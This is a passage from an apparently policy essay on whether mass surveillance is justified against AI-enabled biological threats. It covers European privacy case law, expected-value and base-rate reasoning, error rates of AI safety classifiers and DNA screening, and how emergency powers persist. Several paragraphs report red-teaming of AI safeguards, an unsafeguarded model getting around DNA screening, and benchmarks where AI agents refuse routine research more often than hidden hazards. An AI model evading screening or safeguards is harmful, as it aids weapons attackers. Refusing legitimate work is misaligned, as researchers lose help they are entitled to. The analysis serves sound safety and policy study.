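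The German law was narrow. Officials needed facts suggesting that someone was involved in a serious crime, and could use surveillance only if other methods were hopeless or much more difficult. They could watch only the suspect and presumed contacts, for three months at a time. The Court noted that the law did not permit "exploratory or general surveillance". *Klass* therefore gives little support to a government that wants to watch everyone.

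Hungary gave its anti-terrorism police much more freedom. With the justice minister's approval, they could secretly search homes, open post and record electronic communications, and an application could describe the targets only as a "range of persons". In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the Court called governments' use of advanced technology to prevent attacks, including mass monitoring of communications, a natural consequence of modern terrorism. But it found a violation because the "range" could include virtually anyone in Hungary and the police did not have to show any link between those people and a terrorist threat. The whole process also took place within the executive, with no effective remedy.

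The Court also made the ordinary test stricter, holding that secret surveillance must be strictly necessary both to safeguard democratic institutions in general and to obtain vital intelligence in an individual operation. A commentary in Just Security called this finding unexpected. A system that records everyone would have difficulty meeting the second requirement, because most of its recording would not be part of any individual operation.

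Five years later, the Court was more permissive of mass collection. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned the bulk interception of internet traffic by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ tapped cables likely to carry useful foreign communications. Its computers then searched the traffic using "selectors", such as email addresses, and more complex queries. Analysts could read only what the searches picked out. The Court held that a state may run such a system without suspecting anyone in particular beforehand, because its purpose is mainly preventive. States have wide discretion over whether to use bulk interception, but less over how they run it.

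In return, the Court required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning checks at every stage from the first authorisation to the deletion of the data. It asks whether national law clearly defines:

1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which the authorities may intercept someone's communications;
3. how they obtain authorisation;
4. how they select, examine and use the material;
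5. the precautions they take when sharing it;
6. how long they may intercept and store communications, and when they must erase them;
7. how an independent authority supervises the system and deals with breaches;
8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what it can do about breaches.

The British system had three main faults. A government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. Applications did not state what kinds of selectors GCHQ would use. And analysts could search for identifiable people without prior approval inside the agency. Better procedures could fix all three without reducing the amount of data collected.

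*Big Brother Watch* gives weak support to governments that want to monitor their own populations, though they will probably cite it. The case concerned interception that mostly targets people abroad, whom a state often cannot monitor in any other way, and the Court referred to "serious external threats". It noted that a state may have less intrusive ways to obtain the communications of people on its own territory.

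*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) shows more clearly what the Court will not accept. Russian law required messaging services to store the content of all communications for six months, and data about them for a year. It also required the companies to give the security services direct access and help them decrypt messages. Anton Podchasov used Telegram, which offers "secret chats" that only the sender and recipient can read. The Russian government said terrorists had used these chats to coordinate attacks.

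The Court accepted that criminals use encryption. But it appeared that Telegram could not weaken encryption for suspects alone, and that criminals could exploit any weakness it created. The Court pointed to other methods, such as examining seized phones or planting software on a suspect's device, and held that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate. It concluded that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of electronic communications without sufficient safeguards "impairs the very essence" of the right to privacy.

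A graver threat should not justify a law that destroys the essence of a right. A government could reply that its system, unlike Russia's, had sufficient safeguards. That might answer the Court's objection to direct access, but the Court also objected that Russia stored everyone's communications, including those of people it had no reason to suspect.

### The EU court on keeping everyone's data

The Court of Justice of the European Union has been stricter about mass collection itself. Its leading cases concern traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies keep this data about all their customers. In *Tele2* (2016), it held that national laws also could not require general and indiscriminate retention, even to fight serious crime.

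Some governments worried that they had lost an essential tool. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court confirmed the general ban but allowed an exception for national security. A state may order companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data if it has "sufficiently solid grounds" for believing that it faces a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though the state may extend it if the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision.

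The Court allowed automated analysis of all users' data in the same circumstances. Collecting a person's data in real time requires a valid reason to suspect they are involved in terrorism. In a companion case, the Court ruled that states may not make companies pass everyone's data to intelligence agencies.

The word "foreseeable" could help a government worried about AI. The European Commission of Human Rights required an emergency to be actual or imminent, but a threat can be foreseeable for years before it is either. The evidence that AI models might help someone make a known biological weapon could arguably meet the foreseeability standard if it became stronger. The time limit is a greater obstacle, because the danger may not pass. France has dealt with a lasting threat by renewing its retention order every year.

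Compliance has been uneven. According to *National security and retention of telecommunications data*, constitutional courts in member states have tended to follow the Court of Justice, but some legislatures have expanded retention. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the European Court of Human Rights also found a violation in a Slovenian data retention case two days after *Podchasov*.

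### Four designs put through the test

Suppose a European government wanted to make four of the monitoring schemes compulsory and permanent, without derogating. The case law suggests the following results.

| Design | Legitimate aim | Suitability | Least restrictive means | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording device worn by everyone | Pass | Pass against misuse, if it works; fail against loss of control | Fail | Fail |
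| Automated scanning of all AI chats | Pass | Pass, but weakly | Pass only in a narrow form | Doubtful; fail if it stores or reports widely |
| Mandatory screening of DNA orders | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass, with a limit on storage |
| Reporting by large data centres | Pass | Pass for large training runs | Pass | Pass |

The recording device would fail at the third step. Governments have not yet required every DNA supplier to screen its orders, so they could hardly show that nothing less than watching everyone would work. The device would also fail at the fourth step, because it would record conversations at home as well as electronic messages and so go further than the Russian law in *Podchasov*.

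Bostrom's safeguards, such as blurred images and independent permission to view a recording, would meet some of the criteria in *Big Brother Watch*, but the scale of the collection would remain a problem. The system would interfere with privacy even if no human ever viewed most of the recordings, because the Strasbourg court treats storing data about someone's private life as an interference whatever happens to it later. The government would still have to meet the test if it kept the system on standby, because under *Klass* a law that authorises surveillance can interfere with privacy before anyone uses the power.

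Scanning AI chats is the closest case. The treaties bind states, so this test does not apply directly to a company that scans under its own terms of service. If a law required the scanning, the state would be responsible for it, as Russia was for the storage it required of Telegram. Scanning would miss open-weight models, but it could still stop some attackers, which is probably enough to meet the suitability requirement.

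Proportionality would then depend largely on the design. A classifier that looked only for help with biological weapons, blocked the answer and kept no record would have a reasonable chance of passing the test. Storing every conversation and reporting vague signs of danger to the police would probably fail, because the narrower classifier could prevent much of the same harm. Under EU law, even automated analysis of everyone's traffic data requires a serious threat and a time limit. Questions to a chatbot can reveal far more than traffic data, so a court would be unlikely to accept weaker safeguards. A permanent scanning law would therefore be vulnerable to challenge even if the scanning were narrow.

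Mandatory screening of DNA orders should pass the proportionality test. It covers a small group who know about the check, and it examines the product that an attacker needs. Watching only known suspects would intrude less on everyone else, but it would miss a buyer unknown to the police. The weakest part is storage, because European law limits how long personal data can be kept. A copy of the American policy, which requires records to be kept for at least eight years, would also need a maximum.

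Reporting by data centres raises the fewest privacy problems, because a company can report the size of a training run without identifying its customers. It will become less suitable as training becomes more efficient. If inspectors began to read customers' data, the government would need a new justification.

### If the harm is extinction

The strongest case for the recording device uses expected value, which multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability. If extinction would be incomparably worse than surveillance, even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction seems to justify almost any intrusion.

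Suppose monitoring lowers the probability of extinction by *p*, and extinction would kill *F* people or prevent them from being born. The expected benefit is then *p* × *F* lives. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a reduction of one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If future generations count equally and might include 10<sup>16</sup> people, a reduction of one in a trillion saves 10,000. A court that declined to save that many people in order to protect privacy would look callous.

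But this leaves out the cost. Let *c* be the share of a life's value that monitoring takes from each person who lives under it, and *M* the number of such people. The monitoring is worth having only if *p* × *F* is greater than *c* × *M*. For illustration, take *c* to be 1 per cent:

- If only people alive today count, *F* and *M* are the same, so *p* must be greater than *c*. The monitoring has to cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point.
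- If future people count and the monitoring ends within a lifetime, *F* is vastly larger than *M*. A reduction of about one in 125 million is then enough.
- If future people count but also live under the monitoring, *F* and *M* are about equal again, and the monitoring must again cut the risk by more than one percentage point.

A tiny probability therefore outweighs the intrusion only if future generations count and most of them will be free of the monitoring. Bostrom's panopticon has no dependable end, so it does not clearly meet the second condition. Permanent monitoring might reduce the total risk over many centuries by much more than one percentage point. But a government that claimed such a large effect would need evidence for it.

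Very small probability estimates also deserve little trust. Nobody can tell from experience whether a measure lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million or one in a billion, yet the first reduction has a thousand times the expected benefit of the second. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem with a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Anyone can outweigh an ordinary consideration this way by claiming a large enough benefit. The law requires solid grounds for believing that a threat exists, which excludes such claims before the balancing stage.

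This reply holds against speculative probabilities. It is much weaker against a risk estimated at several per cent on good evidence, because uncertainty about the exact figure is no reason to ignore the risk. Lord Bingham argued similarly in the Belmarsh case that a government unsure of the danger from terrorism should lean towards caution.

The danger of permanent tyranny is a stronger reply because it applies the expected-value reasoning to both sides. Let *q* be the probability that the monitoring system leads to a tyranny nobody can overthrow. If such a tyranny would be about as bad as extinction, the net benefit depends on *p* minus *q*. Someone who defends the device because it might cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would have to be confident that *q* was even smaller. Nobody can honestly claim that about a system that records everyone on earth. This reply therefore becomes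 stronger as the probability that supporters rely on gets smaller.

The risk of tyranny does not rule out every kind of monitoring. Screening DNA orders would give a would-be dictator very little, so *q*, the added risk of tyranny, is close to zero for that scheme. And if the recording device would prevent a likely catastrophe, a small added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

Other critics reject adding up benefits and harms across people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". On this view, benefits to many people do not automatically justify wronging one person. German constitutional law includes a similar idea. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner carrying innocent passengers to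 save a larger number of people on the ground. But the court left open what the state might do against an attack meant to destroy the political community.

This reply only partly succeeds for privacy. The right to privacy is not absolute, and the people whom a pandemic would kill have a right to life that states must protect. Robert Nozick, who defended very strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), declined to say whether those rights might give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". The reply works better against arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. Even without adding up harms across people, we can compare what a particular person has to fear from the danger and from the monitoring. Many people would reasonably refuse to have their whole lives recorded for a one-in-a-million reduction in their chance of death.

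The most useful reply in practice is to start with less restrictive measures, because the government then has to prove how much a more intrusive measure would add to them. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent and a recording device would halve it. Used alone, the device would reduce the risk by half a percentage point. If DNA screening and other narrow measures first removed 80 per cent of the risk, the device would halve only the remaining 0.2 per cent. It would then reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, with the same damage to privacy and the same danger of tyranny.

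Supporters of the device can rightly object that extinction leaves no second chance, so governments cannot wait for mild measures to fail. But officials can find out whether a measure fails before a catastrophe happens. They can place fake orders for dangerous sequences with DNA suppliers, as the MIT researchers did, or pay experts to try to get past an AI model's safeguards. They can also introduce several narrow measures at once.

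The objection would still hold if solid evidence showed a substantial risk and tests showed that the narrow measures could not contain it. Bostrom's world of easy nukes would be such a case. Courts would then probably accept much more intrusion than they have so far, but the government would still have to show that watching everyone would find the attackers in time.

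## How well mass monitoring finds rare threats

Whether monitoring everyone would find attackers in time depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of monitored people or acts that are real threats. For people plotting mass murder, the base rate is so low that most of what even a very accurate detector flags will be false positives, meaning innocent people or acts.

### The base-rate calculation

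The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a billion people use AI models and 100 of them are plotting a biological attack. A detector catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. Now suppose suppliers of synthetic DNA use an equally accurate detector on 50,000 buyers, 10 of whom are plotters.

| | AI users | DNA buyers |
|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 1,000,000,000 | 50,000 |
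| Plotters among them | 100 | 10 |
| Plotters flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 100,000 | About 5 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a plotter | About 0.09% | About 64% |

The detector catches 90% of plotters and flags 0.01% of innocent people, so in both cases a flag multiplies the odds that somebody is a plotter by 9,000 (0.9 divided by 0.0001). For an AI user, the odds rise from about one in ten million to only about one in 1,100. For a DNA buyer, they rise from about one in 5,000 to nine to five in favor.

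Nobody knows the true number of plotters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a database of 89 known biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 23 of which used one. Any such list omits undiscovered plots. Even if plotters were much more common than assumed, at one AI user in a million, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. That rate is roughly the share of people Bostrom thinks nobody could deter. The DNA figures depend more on the assumed number of plotters. With only one among the 50,000 buyers, about 15 per cent of flags would be right, though the number of mistakes would still be manageable.

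### Adding a second review

A second stage of review can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose human reviewers check every flagged AI user, recognise 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly confirm one innocent person in 100. They would pass on 81 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, so 7.5 per cent of confirmed flags would be correct, about 80 times the share after the first stage. They would also miss nine plotters whom the first stage had flagged.

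This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. Suppose a tenth of the wrongly flagged people are virology students, thriller writers and others whose messages would mislead a reviewer too. The reviewers then wrongly confirm all 10,000 of them, along with about 900 of the rest, and the share of confirmed flags that are right drops to 0.7 per cent. If both stages made exactly the same mistakes, the second would clear nobody. A second stage is therefore most useful when reviewers check different evidence, such as whether the person works in a laboratory, instead of rereading the same messages.

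### What a flag can justify

Acting on a flag makes sense when the expected benefit, *P* × *B*, is greater than the expected harm, (1 − *P*) × *C*. Here *P* is the chance that a flagged person is a plotter, *B* is the benefit of acting against a real plotter, and *C* is the harm of doing the same thing to an innocent person. Among the AI users, about 1,100 innocent people are flagged for each plotter, so the benefit has to be more than about 1,100 times the harm.

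A light check passes easily, such as an AI model declining to answer one question or a DNA supplier calling a customer to ask what an order is for. Light checks also need far fewer staff. Checking 100,000 flags for ten minutes each would keep about ten reviewers busy for a year, whereas investigations averaging 100 hours each would need nearly 6,000 investigators.

House searches and arrests are harder to justify, but the formula does not rule them out. If the plot could kill millions, *B* is so large that arresting all 100,000 people might seem worthwhile. The better reason not to arrest them is that the authorities can usually raise *P* first by taking a milder step. In practice, a flag alone justifies only a check that would be tolerable if the person were innocent, since they almost certainly are. Drastic action needs separate evidence that makes guilt likely, unless someone seems about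 to release a pathogen and the milder step would take too long. Courts reason similarly when they ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

### Error rates of AI safeguards

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the most useful published figure for ordinary traffic. It describes a filter for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over a month of real use, the filter refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, down from 0.38 per cent for an earlier version. That is one in 2,000, five times the error rate in the worked example, and it applies per query, not per person. If a billion people each sent one harmless query a day, the filter would wrongly block 500,000 queries a day. Someone who sent a thousand harmless queries in a year would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag if the errors were spread evenly,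 though chemists and biologists probably get far more than their share. This error rate is tolerable for a system that only withholds an answer, but would not be if every flag went to the police.

Nobody can measure what share of real plotters the filter catches, so the company paid people to attack it. In over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The result is impressive, but it measures how hard the filter is to break, and a plotter who asked only innocent-looking questions would not need to break it.

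Refusal rates vary widely among other models. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts write 398 biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the 52 models tested refused from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent of the dangerous questions and answered 75 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. OpenAI's June 2026 model refused 66 per cent of the dangerous questions and answered 99 per cent of the harmless ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a refusal rate of 64.6 per cent ranked second among 13 models.

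These rates also change quickly. Within three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30 per cent, while those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. An error rate that a government cites when passing a law may be out of date before the law takes effect.

Safeguards do much worse when the danger is hidden. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compares 61 routine research tasks, adapted from published work, with 46 fictional tasks that look like research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the AI agents refused 7 to 74 per cent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often, so a refused task was usually slightly less likely to be hazardous than one picked at random from the test. The test was deliberately hard because the hazardous tasks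 were written without obvious warning words, but a careful attacker would avoid those words too.

Systems that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio takes this as a sign that the safeguards react mainly to surface words such as "pathogen". If so, two filters of this kind would tend to flag the same innocent biologist, and the second would add little. Anthropic's two stages use different information. A probe that needs little compute screens everything by reading the model's internal activity, then a second stage that needs more compute combines the probe with a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. The company found that each detected things the other missed. An earlier version by Cunningham and colleagues used text classifiers for both stages and sent about 10 per cent of traffic to the second, a rate that would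 be unworkable if a first-stage flag had any consequence for the user.

### Error rates of DNA screening

DNA screening tools have a better record on known threats. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, developers ran their tools on sequences without knowing which ones NIST had classed as dangerous. Every tool flagged more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 per cent of all sequences correctly.

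Even so, 97 per cent accuracy is far worse than one false flag in 10,000. If the tools flagged 3 per cent of innocent buyers, they would produce about 1,500 false flags among the 50,000 buyers in the worked example, alongside nine or ten real ones. The real rate is probably lower, because most orders look nothing like a pathogen, but small tests cannot show how much lower. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool's false-positive rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless sequences without a single false flag.

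*BioFirewall* (2026) tested five general-purpose AI models as screeners for toxin-like sequences. They detected between 1 and 78 per cent of these sequences and wrongly flagged between 0 and 18 per cent of harmless ones. The model that detected the most toxin-like sequences also wrongly flagged the most harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged none, but it assessed only 82 harmless sequences, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent.

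Experts also do not always agree on what counts as dangerous. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* compares four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their harmless relatives and other sources. The systems agreed on just over 80 per cent of the sequences. Many of the disputed ones would be hard for anyone to classify, and the project has since produced a shared rubric that settles some of them.

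Attackers can also disguise a sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences no longer closely resembled the originals. heise online's *Study* reports that they submitted more than 75,000 variants to four commercial screening systems and that thousands got through. After the developers patched their tools, the systems detected on average 97 per cent of the variants that computer modelling rated likely to keep their function, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The remaining 3 per cent matters more than it would in ordinary use, because an attacker can submit many variants and needs only one to get through.

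Catching unfamiliar threats can increase false flags. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) tested similarity-based screening on toxins from families absent from the reference list. To miss no more than about 5 per cent of these toxins, the screening had to flag every harmless sequence as well. Adding a panel of AI judges and a second measure of similarity eliminated misses in all ten trials and false flags in nine. But these additions rely on public descriptions of each sequence, which a dishonest customer might not supply, and the sample contained only 200 hazards.

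AI models have also become better at evading DNA screening. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards found a way around a commercial screening algorithm on most attempts. The method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice, and the version with safeguards refused the task. DNA screening therefore needs regular retesting against new ways of disguising sequences, as well as a low error rate on the old ones.

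### American phone records

From 2006, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under court orders and kept them for five years. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. Analysts started from a number with a suspected link to terrorism and traced its contacts, then the contacts of those contacts.

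The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, reviewed the programme in 2014 with access to classified briefings. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. A few weeks earlier, a presidential review group had concluded that investigators could readily have obtained the useful information in time with conventional orders.

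Rachel Brand, one of two dissenting PCLOB members, objected that a preventive programme should not have to prove it has already stopped an attack. This objection is fair for a programme in its first years, but it weakens with time. It also does not address the review group's finding, which was about whether collecting everyone's records added anything to ordinary requests about suspects.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those within two steps of an approved number. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million phone numbers. From 2016 to 2018 it received over 1.1 billion, including duplicates.

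All this produced 15 intelligence reports. In a statement in PCLOB's 2020 report, members of the Board said the FBI found the reports largely redundant and received unique information from only two. The members attributed this partly to changes in technology since the first programme began. The NSA had already shut the programme down in 2019.

Both programmes started from a suspicious phone number instead of scanning everyone for suspicious behaviour, as the detector in the worked example does. They are better evidence on the narrower question of how much a store of everybody's data helps investigators who already have suspects. For phone records, it helped very little.

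### Israel's phone tracking

In March 2020, Israel told its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, to use mobile-phone data to find people who had been within two metres of a COVID-19 patient for at least 15 minutes. The Health Ministry ordered those people to isolate. The legal basis changed several times, and the Supreme Court eventually curtailed the programme.

The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* reports that by early August 2020 the Shin Bet had located 499,577 contacts of 43,250 patients. Of those contacts, 17,719 tested positive, or about 3.5 per cent, so the service identified about 27 people who did not test positive for each one who did. Among contacts whom investigators found by interviewing patients, about 24 per cent tested positive.

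This comparison somewhat understates how well the tracking worked. Patients readily name the people they live with, who are the most likely to catch the virus, and a person who really was close to a patient may not become infected. The Shin Bet said its figure later rose to 4.6 per cent. After adjusting for relatives and duplicates, the Health Ministry put it at 7.3 per cent for the second period of operation, which is still less than a third of the rate for interviews.

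The tracking found many patients. By 10 May it had detected 4,089 cases, according to a Health Ministry figure reported by Kabir (2020) in *Spy Agency's Phone Surveillance Detected a Third of Israel's Covid-19 Cases*. An audit by the State Comptroller credited the Shin Bet with locating almost 30 per cent of confirmed patients. In reply, the Shin Bet told The Jerusalem Post, in *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens*, that tracking alone had located 59,326 people, or 35.8 per cent of those infected. A later audit by the State Comptroller of Israel (2021) found that interviews and tracking together had identified 48 per cent of 598,207 confirmed cases before they tested positive.

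These figures do not measure how many infections the tracking prevented. That depends on how early people received the message, whether they obeyed it and whether more interviewers could have found them. The comptroller recommended expanding interviews. When the government later planned to bring tracking back, he repeated that many people had isolated unnecessarily, according to Ynet News' *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'*. The tracking also disrupted one of the Shin Bet's departments and exposed some of the agency's capabilities.

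Israel's task was far easier than finding a plotter. Infection was common, and the service knew whom to start with. A laboratory test could also confirm or rule out most suspected cases within days, while no comparable test exists for an intention to kill.

### Official claims for Section 702

American officials' strongest case for surveillance is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lapsed in June 2026. It let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Value of U.S. Person Queries* (2026) states that in 2025, 63 per cent of articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's classified intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA, as did 24 per cent of the NSA's reports. The CIA credited the programme with information behind 90 per cent of its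 disruptions of synthetic drugs.

Such percentages show that analysts use the data heavily, but not how often it changed a decision or whether the same fact was available elsewhere. An article can contain a minor detail from Section 702 and still rest mainly on other sources. Public summaries easily lose this distinction. For example, KVCR, a public radio station in California, carried a summary stating that more than 60 per cent of the briefing "relies on" the programme.

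Individual cases are better evidence. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes a planned mass-casualty attack on a concert in Europe, which Section 702 information helped to discover and prevent. In 2023 the FBI looked up a suspect in Section 702 data and stopped a potentially imminent attack on American infrastructure less than a month after first identifying the suspect. Outsiders cannot check how much the data contributed, and officials choose which successes to declassify. But the cases are specific, and stopping a plot comes much closer to making a concrete difference than anything PCLOB found for phone records.

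The 2026 report has an obvious weakness, which is that staff wrote it and the full Board never voted on it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that only one member remained after President Trump pushed for the three Democrats to resign. However, the Board had also judged Section 702 valuable in 2014, the same year it found almost no value in bulk phone records, so it was evidently not just approving or rejecting whatever the agencies wanted.

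Section 702 is still weak support for monitoring everyone. PCLOB stresses that the program is not bulk collection, because analysts must select each foreign target individually. It had about 350,000 targets in 2025, far fewer than mass monitoring would cover. Its successes suggest that surveillance works better when investigators start with a reason to look at a particular person.

### Deterrence and disasters that never happen

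Counts of flags and arrests leave out people whom monitoring deters. If would-be attackers know that DNA suppliers check every order, some may never place one, so a programme that catches nobody could still be preventing attacks. Checks can deter even people who don't fear prison, because they still want the attack to succeed and may give up if they expect a supplier to refuse.

Monitoring could also be pushing attackers towards open-weight models and careless DNA suppliers. Innocent people change their behaviour too. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after news of NSA surveillance broke in 2013. Almost all of those readers must have been harmless, so a fall in suspicious activity is poor evidence that plotters have stopped.

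A government can learn even less from the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose, again for illustration, that the risk of an engineered pandemic is 1 per cent a year without monitoring and 0.5 per cent with it. The chance of twenty years without a pandemic is then about 82 per cent without monitoring and 90 per cent with it, so twenty such years would be only weak evidence that monitoring works. On these numbers, it would take about 460 years without a pandemic for the evidence to favour that view by ten to one. For the same reason, critics cannot use the absence of a pandemic to show that monitoring is useless.

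Governments can learn more from events that happen often enough to count. Besides placing fake DNA orders, they can have testers pose as plotters among an AI company's users and see how many the company's reviewers recognise. They can also count how often a flag led to something investigators did not already know, as PCLOB did with the FBI's two unique reports. Planted cases cover only the tricks that testers think of, so a system that catches all of them can still miss a real attacker.

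## How temporary powers become permanent

A government can learn little about whether monitoring works from years without a catastrophe, so those years give it little reason to stop. Similarly, many emergency powers outlast their emergencies because no event proves that the danger has passed. Governments have made such powers last in four main ways: treating the threat as continuous, renewing the powers routinely, copying them into ordinary law, and keeping the staff and equipment.

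### Threats without an end

Israel declared a state of emergency in May 1948, days after independence and in the middle of a war, and has never ended it. It also kept the Defence (Emergency) Regulations, which Britain had issued in Palestine in 1945 and used mostly against the Jewish community. In 1951 the opposition leader Menachem Begin called the regulations Nazi, tyrannical and immoral. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) compares this with his position as prime minister a quarter of a century later, when his government reformed the rules on detention but said that Israel had been under siege since its establishment and could not give up special measures.

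Israel derogated from the Covenant in 1991, citing "continuous threats and attacks" on its very existence, according to *Emergency and Escape* (2011), a statistical study of derogations by Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss. The danger was real, since Israel had by then fought four wars with its neighbours. But the threat dated from the founding of the state, and there was no agreed point at which the emergency would end.

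A long emergency also becomes hard to end because other laws come to depend on it. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, wrote many ordinary statutes to apply only during the emergency, including one on the supply of goods and services. Ending the emergency would cancel them all at once. In 2012 the Supreme Court dismissed a civil liberties group's 13-year-old challenge to the emergency, partly because the government was slowly rewriting those statutes.

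Egypt's state of emergency began in October 1981, after Islamist militants assassinated President Anwar Sadat, and lasted until the end of May 2012. It let the authorities hold people without charge and try them in special courts. Egypt executed the assassins within months, but parliament kept renewing the emergency. President Hosni Mubarak promised in 2005 to replace it with a counter-terrorism law, but by 2010 the government was justifying it as a response to terrorism and drug trafficking in general. The emergency ended only after an uprising removed Mubarak.

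Egypt's 2014 constitution was meant to prevent another prolonged emergency. It limits a state of emergency to three months, renewable once with a two-thirds vote in parliament. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared an emergency after church bombings in April 2017. Each time the extension expired, the government waited briefly and declared a new emergency, a practice that continued until October 2021. Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, notes that some states have remained in a near-perpetual emergency despite such safeguards.

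### Renewal as routine

In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days later. It allowed the police to hold suspects for up to seven days and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian. They were due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed them repeatedly, usually every year, and re-enacted them in new versions. The detentions in *Brogan* took place under one of the later versions. Jenkins wrote in his memoirs that he would have been horrified in 1974 to learn that the Act would still be law almost two decades later.

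Parliament replaced it with the Terrorism Act 2000, which has no end date. By then the threat that had produced the powers was fading, and the main paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland were on ceasefire. But a judge's inquiry into what laws Britain would need if peace there lasted had recommended permanent legislation, partly because of international terrorism.

The United States has renewed emergencies on a larger scale. The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, including one that President Roosevelt had declared over the banking crisis in 1933. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

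Presidents can easily extend an emergency by publishing a notice, and they have done so repeatedly. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38 national emergencies in effect in February 2021. The oldest, which President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, was still in force in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Carter declared another over Iran in April 1980, and in January 1981 he revoked its prohibitions but left the emergency in effect. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) writes that President Trump's use of emergency powers outstrips that of his predecessors.

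Most of these emergencies freeze the property of particular foreigners, so renewing them has little effect on the American public. But a president can use an old declaration for a new purpose. President Biden used the 2015 emergency over foreign hacking, which presidents had kept in force through yearly notices, to propose reports on AI training.

A shorter time limit does not necessarily make officials think harder about whether to extend an emergency. Peru's constitution limits an emergency to 60 days but permits a new declaration afterwards, and repeated declarations kept the country in a nearly continuous emergency. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that Peru filed an average of 16.5 derogations a year from 1983 to 1992, far more than any other country.

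France's order to retain everyone's traffic and location data follows the same pattern. In April 2021 its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, held that the government could continue to require retention if it regularly reassessed the threat to national security. The prime minister issued the first one-year order that October, and the government has renewed it annually. Renewal is the safer choice for a minister even if the records are seldom useful, because letting the order lapse would save little money and would lose records that nobody could recreate after an attack.

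### Copies in ordinary law

On the night of 13 November 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law that France had passed for the war in Algeria. Officials could order people to stay at home, and police could search houses without a judge's permission, which they did more than 4,000 times. Parliament extended the emergency six times.

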